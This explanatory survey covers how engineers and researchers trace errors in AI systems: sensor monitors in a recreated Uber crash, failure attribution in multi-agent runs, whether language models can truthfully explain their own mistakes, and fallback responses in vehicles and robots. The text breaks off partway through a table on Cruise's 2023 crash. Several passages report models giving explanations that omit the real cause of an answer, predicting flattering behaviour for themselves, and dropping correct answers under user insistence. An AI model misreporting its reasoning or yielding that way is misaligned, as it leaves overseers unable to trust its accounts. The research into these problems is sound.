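Gilpin recreated the accident in a simulator. The vision monitor flagged the changing labels as unreasonable, because one object can't be all three things, but found that their location was consistent. The LiDAR monitor classed a large object moving across the road as reasonable. The monitor for brakes, steering and power showed that the car was travelling fast in a straight line. The LiDAR object met all three conditions for a threat, so the synthesizer discounted the vision labels. It recommended slowing down and veering because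 the car was moving too fast to stop suddenly.

This shows that the rules can produce a sensible explanation of a known accident, but it is weak evidence that they would have prevented the accident. The simulator could not show a pedestrian with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the LiDAR data by hand and supplied the changing labels. In the real car, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled such braking whenever the computer was driving, so a correct diagnosis would have helped only if the car could act on it.

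Gilpin also inserted errors into real driving data by giving objects the wrong label or size. When a pedestrian was labeled "traffic cone", the architecture flagged the object as too tall for a cone. It classified 93.5% of cases correctly, compared with 88.9% when it always relied on the same part and 85.6% when it reported every part's errors without a synthesizer. The method is well suited to errors that break a rule about size, but it would have more trouble with a plausible mistake that was consistent across all the parts.

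A user can query the synthesizer to find which facts would have changed its conclusion. The answer shows how the rules would apply to different facts, but someone would still have to rerun the car to confirm that those facts would have changed the accident. *POIROT* (2026) applies a related idea to a team of language-model agents that audit one another in a medical setting. Any combination of seven components, including hardware and people, may be at fault, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible diagnoses.

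### The decisive error in an agent's run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser, and several agents may share a task. Their mistakes can stay hidden for many steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the one ranked just below it. The final answer, at step 19, was five films instead of six. The retrieval was correct and the final step only repeated the count, so the error to fix is at step 16.

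Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this the decisive error: the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each. The table compares methods that use a language model to find them:

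| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, whole run at once (2025) | 53.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2, whole run at once (2026) | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The first three rows average the results for two kinds of run, while the last two pool all 184 runs. In 2025, even the better method for finding the faulty step barely beat guessing. DeFA improves on this by building a graph of which earlier steps each step took information from. It then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

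Newer models also do better without such help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which average 29. Their ranking on long runs is unreliable, because the scores imply that there were only 28 such runs.

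Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small open models. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, while the best prompting method found it in 14%. As in earlier comparisons, the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. The researchers also transferred some of the information to the model's answers by identifying attention heads that tend to focus on the faulty step and using them to steer the heads that write the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30%.

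### Are the labels right?

These scores depend on human judgements about what would have happened. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14 of them. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

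Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that changed records in a database. They replayed each failed run to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right records. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change. In the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked where it did so. On three sets of runs made up mostly of these failures, a rule that named the last step without reading the run was right 67% to 96% of the time.

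Failures in which an agent gives up can also be hard to notice. Naagarajan and Streif flagged runs whose activations were far from those of successful runs. This method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for transcript length. However, if 5% of runs fail and the threshold is set to flag 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the alarms are correct.

In a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known because its creators planted the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 examples. However, planted errors seem easier to find. Given the whole run, GLM-5.2 named the right step in 70% of a sample of these runs, compared with 18% on the original dataset. DeFA raised the 70% figure to 80%.

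In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found one reason. In the runs of one agent system, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100%, but they had learned this misleading cue. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without fine-tuning fell by at most 9.

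On another dataset, a simple classifier that read one step at a time found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A high score on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a method will diagnose the failures that agents produce on their own.

### Changing a step and running it again

Most of these methods identify a likely cause from a finished transcript, but something that appears in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure in teams of agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that MAST's creators found one of these types, failure to verify results, is also common in successful runs.

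DoVer treats a suspected cause as a hypothesis and tests it. It keeps everything before the suspected step, edits the instruction or plan there, and runs the agents again from that point. Success on the task supports the hypothesis, while failure counts against it if the agents followed the edit. On two sets of tasks, 18% and 28% of the failed attempts became successes, and the tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses, leaving the rest undecided.

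A success after an edit doesn't prove that the edit was responsible. Agents behave partly at random, so if 25% of failed runs would succeed on a second try anyway, a 28% success rate after editing is very weak evidence that the edits helped. An edit that supplies a good new plan might also rescue a run regardless of what had gone wrong. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure, which fits the idea that an error can have more than one cause.

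Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to rerun the unedited history as a control and measure how closely a restored run matches the original. In one test, they restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states did not include the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. The differences never changed the final grade in this test, which used a fixed script instead of a language model. However, none of the rerunning methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed had measured how closely restored runs matched the original.

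A control can also change just one property of the history. In one experiment, researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The model then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Only the apparent source had changed, so the model must have let the error stand partly because the claim appeared in its own reasoning.

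The agent may not be at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to first rule out the grading program and the computing environment as causes, for example by running the same work in a different environment and seeing whether it still fails.

The methods differ in what they require and in whether they test a cause by changing it:

| Method | What it needs | Does it test the cause? |
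|---|---|---|
| Error prediction and slice discovery | Labelled test cases, plus features or records about them | No |
| Influence functions | Training data and the model's weights | Only if someone retrains the model |
| Gilpin's monitors | Output from every part, and hand-written rules | No |
| Reading a transcript, as in DeFA | A record of the run | No |
| Probes for the faulty step | Activations and labelled failures | No |
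| Editing and rerunning, as in DoVer | A state that can be restored, and repeated runs | Yes, if unedited reruns serve as a control |

Testing a possible cause can take far more computing than suggesting one. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 hours on graphics processors to check their influence scores by retraining, whereas rerunning an agent from a saved step takes only part of the computing of one run. Developers can therefore use the less demanding methods to choose a few likely causes and test only those with interventions.

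## Can a model correctly explain its own mistakes?

Tracing a model's mistake from outside takes records, rules or repeated runs. Developers could skip much of this work if they could ask the model why it went wrong and trust the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (October 2026) asked six models this question after they had tried to guess who wrote three short texts.

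Three students had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. A 17-year-old wrote, in formal, cautious language, that they were content with life but unsure whether they were happy. A 28-year-old wrote that happiness comes from within, and a 45-year-old hoped for ice-hockey season tickets. Lee asked each model to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders and to state its confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right answer and asked what had led the model to its choices.

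| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The first two columns show sessions whose prompt did not mention where the texts came from. Guessing would match 33% correctly. The weakest models usually attributed the teenager's text to one of the adults, apparently because the text was formal.

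DeepSeek V4's explanations named this bias far more often than any other model's, and 108 of the 114 began by thanking the user, but the model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that the model most fluent in naming the bias was also the most affected by it. This slightly overstates the difference, since GPT-4o was only two percentage points more accurate. GPT-4o made much the same errors but almost never mentioned stereotypes, so how often a model's explanations name the bias seems to have little to do with how strongly the bias affects its answers.

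DeepSeek V4's explanations may still have been correct, because its errors do fit the stereotype. But anyone who had seen the texts, the guesses and the right answers could have written the same explanations. Lee also added a sentence to the prompt warning that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, while DeepSeek V4's did not detectably change.

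The study used a single task with three texts, which Lee chose because they contradict the stereotype. It had no human comparison group. Lee identified mentions of stereotyping by searching for the word, so the search would have missed an explanation that described the bias in other terms. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply its explanation to a new guess.

### Confabulation and planted cues

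People also give convincing explanations that leave out the real cause. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

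Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes it, much as an observer would. A confabulation is a plausible explanation that does not reflect the process behind the behaviour. It doesn't have to be a lie, since the shoppers presumably believed their explanations.

The researchers could recognize the confabulations because they had arranged the stockings and knew that nothing but position distinguished them. Tests of language models work in a similar way:

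1. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. The tester asks it again with a planted cue, such as "Hint: A".
3. If the answer changes to A, and repeated trials rule out chance, the hint caused the change.
4. The tester asks the model to explain its answer and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

If the explanation discusses only the subject of the question, it omits a cause that the tester knows affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations can misstate the causes of their answers in this way.

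A fair score must also include cases where the cue made no difference. Suppose a hint changes 40 of 100 answers. A model that always blamed the hint would be right about those 40 but wrong about the other 60. Even a model that passes the test may fail with kinds of cue that the tester did not think to plant.

### Are self-descriptions about the model itself?

If models' explanations come from general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's often do, a model's description of itself should fit other models about equally well. *Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, tested this with nine sets of behavioural measurements. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another, separately for each exam subject. The models had to predict such rates for themselves. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means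 no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The results suggest that self-prediction can fail at several stages. First, there may be little to know about one model in particular. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. In tests where an agent is under pressure to break an airline's rules, the share was as high as about 97%, so a failure to predict behaviour there is better evidence that a model is poor at self-prediction.

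A model may also lack information about the situation. Showing it the exact questions helped a lot, but even then it predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. Its answers then correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. The models therefore seem to have a moderately good idea of how AI assistants behave but to know hardly anything about how they differ from one another.

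Even a model with the right information may give a flattering answer about itself. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an insistent user on any subject, but it did.

Fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it behaved before fine-tuning. Larger models did not do detectably better, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

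These results concern rates across many situations. The study points out that no single run of the network contains such a rate, though a run might contain the cause of a particular answer. A model could therefore judge its general habits poorly and still have some access to what is happening inside it as it answers.

### Concept injection

The most direct test of such access is to change a model's internal state and ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To find the activations that represent "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while it answered whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt explained the experiment but did not name the concept.

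Lindsey set four criteria for introspection:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's written output, where the model could simply read it.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state, such as that a thought is out of place, before putting it into words.

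The last criterion excludes a model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finishes it with "bread" only because the injection makes that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there was an injected thought, and counted a success only if the model reported one before naming the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. None of the standard models reported an injection in 100 trials in which nothing was injected. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

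Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and then that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections made the output incoherent. Even successful reports often included details that nobody could verify, such as how the thought felt, and Lindsey thinks the models may have made these up. He acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

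Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain a mistake. He inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations *before* that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence that the model has real access to that state. The second account was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, so a report can be grounded in a model's internal state and give the wrong cause.

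### How models detect an injection

Later studies repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Gemma 3 27B has features that make it answer "No" by default. An injection activates other features, which suppress the "No" features. This mechanism resembles the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

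The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability only after training on pairs of better and worse answers; training it to imitate good answers was not enough.

Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability, probably because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at one injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found something similar when testing whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect an injection made earlier in the conversation. At first, the injection raised the probability of "Yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but with a more informative prompt, the model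 detected 39.9% of injections. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no sign of a change.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave models a prompt with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked the models to report where the injection had occurred. They read the answer from the first token, so the models could not pick up clues from their own output. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected the concepts used for these figures because the models located them well. The model that scored 44% also reported a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

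Two small groups of attention heads were mostly responsible for the model's answers. About 32 "gate" heads influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two "router" heads influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models mostly reported no change, even when the router heads still supplied a position. A model can therefore report no change even though its network contains the location of one.

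### Introspection or a general sense that something is odd?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these experiments show less than they seem to. If every trial is either normal or altered, a model can do well by detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing an altered internal state from an odd prompt. They added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

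They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models, so the models could have predicted the labels from the text. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent facts *about* its internal states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a limit could be highly accurate without representing such facts.

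Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria. In a control, they put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting the concept, and the models rarely identified where it appeared. Odd text alone therefore doesn't explain their result, although it may explain others.

Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". For someone trying to correct an error, the practical difference is between detecting a problem and identifying its cause. Detecting something unusual may be enough reason to stop and check an answer. To explain the error, the model would also have to distinguish a misleading prompt from a fault in its own processing, and the models in Singh and colleagues' test often failed to do this.

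### Training models to explain themselves

It may be easier to train a model to explain itself accurately than to find one that already does. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models could then report these weights accurately, although nobody could have guessed them from the questions. The reports might still come from stored facts about the model rather than from observing each decision as it happens.

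Explanations used to train a model go out of date as the model changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026) that this matters less than expected. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with and without a planted hint and recorded its answers. They used these answers to derive the correct reply when the model is asked how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They then trained the model on these replies, with a penalty for changes in its ordinary answers.

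The ordinary answers changed somewhat anyway. On some questions, the original model had followed the hint but the trained model no longer did, so the explanations in the training data were now wrong for the trained model. In such cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the effect disappeared, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

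The researchers then deliberately changed the model's behaviour by also teaching it answers to nonsense questions during the explanation training, without explanations for them. For 90.5% of these questions, and 79.8% of new nonsense questions, the model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. A model that had only the explanation training did no better than chance at predicting this model's behaviour.

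The explanations also seem to share a mechanism with the answers. When the researchers copied activations from one question to another, the copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

The training data can come from a different model. Replacing all of Qwen's explanations in the training data with those of a Llama model, which agreed with them only 53% of the time, lowered accuracy from 88% to 69%. But the explanations Qwen gave after training still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's.

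This is the best evidence here that a model's explanations can follow the actual causes of its answers. It is compatible with the poor transfer in *Strangers to Themselves*, which tested habits across many situations, while Guo and colleagues asked about the effect of one cue on one answer. However, they named the suspected cause in their question, so the model only had to judge whether the hint mattered. A developer who asks why an answer was wrong needs the model to find the cause among everything in the prompt and the training data. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on a single type of cue, and leave open whether broader training would work as well.

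### Admitting an error and explaining it

A model can also learn to report that it did something wrong without explaining why. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes training models to report where they fell short.

Suppose a user asks for a complete summary of at most 100 words and the model writes 140. If the model admits that the summary is 40 words too long, anyone can check this by counting. But counting can't confirm the model's explanation that it put completeness before length. To test that, someone would have to run the model again under changed conditions, for example without the request for completeness, and see whether the summary gets shorter.

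A model's admission of a mistake is useful even if the model can't explain the mistake, because it shows a person where to look. But unless someone points out the mistake, the model has to detect it before it can admit it. In Lee's study, the user told the models about their errors, so their willingness to admit them doesn't show whether they could have found them alone. A model that has learned a false fact may not admit the error when asked to confess its mistakes.

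### What if the self-assessment is wrong?

Agolli argued in November 2026 that requiring a system to withdraw any conclusion it judges unjustified can make it worse at correcting its mistakes. Agolli builds on the finding that probes can detect more of a model's errors than its self-assessment does.

An agent might correctly conclude that a piece of software has a security flaw, then receive a warning from a reliable reviewer that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that the belief is not justified. It can look like a defect even when the process that keeps the conclusion has better information than the process that criticizes it.

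Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that have all received such a warning. The reasoning is sound in 100 cases and unsound in 900. An internal signal, which the self-assessment cannot use, is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. The self-assessment has a clue of its own, such as the result of a rough check. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving one up scores zero:

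| Rule | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the internal signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep those with the signal, unless the self-assessment rejects them | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases, yet giving it a veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that have the signal and that the self-assessment rejects. Because the signal is much more common in sound cases, most of these conclusions (57) are sound, and the veto wrongly rejects them.

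Training the system until its conclusions and self-assessments agree does not solve the problem, because the self-assessment could learn to approve everything, which would remove the criticism along with the conflict. Agolli recommends giving the self-assessment access to the missing signal, keeping its independent checks, and treating a rejection as a reason to investigate. Suppose each check deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning is sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the 57 sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points.

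The example shows only that such a system is possible. It assumes a strong signal, 19 times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. If that ratio fell below about 15, keeping the disputed conclusions would no longer be worthwhile under the same scoring. Agolli also points out that the evidence from language models concerns whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound, and that no study has shown that a current system fits the description. The risk of obeying a poor self-assessment is better established. Agolli cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models reviewed their answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

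## What do vehicles, robots and medical systems do when they meet something new?

Investigating a doubtful conclusion takes time. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres a second, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do when a detector raises an alarm. Engineers call this planned response a fallback.

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) summarizes a report on this problem by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The report recommends that a car slow down, take more pictures and gather more data when its machine-learning component is very uncertain. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the report's committee, also wants systems to detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson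 and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, adds two further responses, which are calling a human operator and retraining the system afterwards.

| Response | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and gather more data | Time, and sensors that can supply new information | A second blurred picture is no clearer than the first |
| Switch to a simpler backup | A backup that is safe in the present situation | The system misreads the situation and picks the wrong backup |
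| Call a person | Someone who is free and can respond in time | Too many calls arrive at once |
| Retrain later | Records of the new input, with correct labels | The next new input is different |

George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, but engineers want safety-critical systems to have an error rate of about one in a billion. At 97%, a system would make 30 million errors in a billion decisions. No detector described so far comes close to closing that gap alone, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm from errors.

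After an alarm, developers still need to find the cause to know what to fix. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the developers designed for, so they could keep the car in Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images, in which case they need to add more. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign because of poor training settings, in which case they need to change the training.

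Developers can't use their earlier tests as evidence that a vehicle will handle unfamiliar inputs safely, although Hodge and colleagues also note that such inputs aren't necessarily unsafe. A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still be unsafe, because the remaining 1% can include serious hazards.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A detector with an FPR95 of 10%, which is a good result on most image benchmarks, catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 1.8% of the 5,085 alarms are real, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 42 hours to check them all.

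Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one unfamiliar input outweighs the drawbacks of about 56 responses (5,085 / 90). That may well be true of slowing down briefly, but it may not be true of an emergency stop on a motorway. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise's robotaxis, it noted that needless hard braking and immobilized vehicles can both increase the risk of a crash.

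Designers can therefore start with a minor response that also serves as a second test. Suppose the car slows down and takes more pictures after every alarm, and this clears 98% of the false alarms but keeps 90% of the real ones. About 100 false alarms and 81 real ones remain, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are real, which makes a more disruptive response easier to justify. This works only if the new pictures add information. If glare caused the false alarm, ten more pictures from the same angle may show the same glare.

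A conformal threshold can hold false alarms at 5% as long as familiar inputs keep resembling the calibration data, but a change in the environment, such as the first week of fog, could cause far more false alarms.

### DARPA's competency programme

An operator who knows that a vehicle performs badly in the dark can avoid sending it out at night. In 2019 DARPA launched Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme to develop systems that could give users this kind of information. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a passenger who uses such information to choose a vehicle. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. The programme is now complete, according to DARPA's *CAML* page.

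BAE Systems, a defence company, developed a system called MindfuL under the programme. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* explains how it works:

1. During training, MindfuL groups features of the sensor data into topics, such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny". It stores these along with how well the main system performed.
2. In use, it describes the current scene with the same topics and compares it with the stored experiences.
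3. It calculates the relative entropy, which measures how far one set of proportions differs from another. If the difference is statistically significant, it alerts the operator to an unfamiliar situation.
4. It predicts how well the main system will perform, based on past performance, and may recommend an action such as manual control.

For example, if the stored scenes are 90% "clear" and 10% "dark" and the current scene has the opposite proportions, the relative entropy is 2.5 bits. If the proportions are the same, it is zero.

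BAE's evaluation is more useful than the announcements, but it is limited. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) tested the approach on a network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. The competency system scored over 95% at identifying the conditions that affected performance. In 90% of trials, it also correctly predicted the network's "strategy", meaning which group of similar activation patterns an image would produce. Its estimates of performance scored 80% when it used only a few combinations of conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned.

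These figures show that the system could describe performance in a simulator with known kinds of weather and lighting, but not how it would handle a kind of condition missing from the simulator or whether it did better than a simple softmax threshold. An operator would most want to know how often the network meets their requirements. Planer and Sierchio define this as reliability but give no figure for it.

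### Do people use a robot's self-assessment?

A warning helps only if it leads to better decisions. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, asked 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a partly hidden map. Participants could steer the robot themselves or let it drive, and the task failed if the robot fell into a crater. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations of the route and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

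Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without any, although participants' stated trust in the robot hardly changed. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they received a report, so they may have abandoned some tasks that would otherwise have failed. The researchers did not include participants who received random reports in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy and how much from receiving any warning at all.

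A forecast made before a robot sets out can become outdated, for instance if debris falls onto the route. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot compares each observation with its predictions and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose it gives three possible positions probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The index is 0.30 if the robot ends up in the first position and 0.05 if it ends up in the second. When the index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs its simulations again and sends the supervisor a new forecast. The method responded to unexpected observations in both simulated and live navigation tests, and it doesn't have to rerun the simulations at every step.

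A robot can also respond to a predicted failure without human help by taking another route. The method in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) predicts where the robot's perception is likely to cause failures and updates these predictions as the robot drives. Navigation failures were more than 80% less frequent than with earlier planners that estimated competence without predicting perception errors.

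*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) studied when an image classifier should ask for help. It compared two versions that were both 80% accurate. One used its softmax probability as its confidence, and the other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The version with the separate network increased participants' trust by about 40% and the team's performance by about 5%. But each of the two rounds had only eight participants, recruited from the laboratory that developed the system. The images showed everyday things that almost anyone can label, such as cats and ships, so people were an unusually dependable fallback.

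### Learning blind spots from corrections

Some errors are hard for a system to predict because it can't distinguish the situations that cause them from safe ones. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) describes a method that researchers at MIT and Microsoft developed for this problem. In their example, a driverless car doesn't pull over for an ambulance with its siren on because it lacks the sensors to tell the ambulance from a large white car.

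After the system is trained in simulation, a person monitors it in the real world and takes over when it makes a mistake or is about to. Each of the system's actions is labeled unacceptable if the person intervenes and acceptable otherwise. The person can also demonstrate the task while the system checks where its own plan differs.

Suppose the car passes a large white vehicle ten times, and the person intervenes only once, when it is an ambulance. The researchers use the Dawid-Skene algorithm instead of a majority vote, which would label the situation safe. The algorithm estimates both how reliable the labels are and which situations are blind spots. Suppose it estimates that blind spots produce 10% unacceptable labels, while safe situations produce 1% because people sometimes intervene needlessly. One unacceptable label in ten is then about four times as likely for a blind spot as for a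 safe situation. The output is the probability that each situation is a blind spot, and the system can ask a person what to do when that probability is high.

The researchers tested the method in video games, with a simulated human making the corrections. Matheson gives no scores and describes use with real cars and robots as a next step. Even if the map is accurate, the car can't distinguish the ambulance from the white car. It would have to ask about every large white vehicle, and in this example nine out of ten questions would be unnecessary. Adding a microphone to detect sirens would solve the problem more directly. The method also depends on a person noticing the error, so it can't find a blind spot that never comes up while someone is watching.

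### Cruise's October 2023 crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact:

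| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
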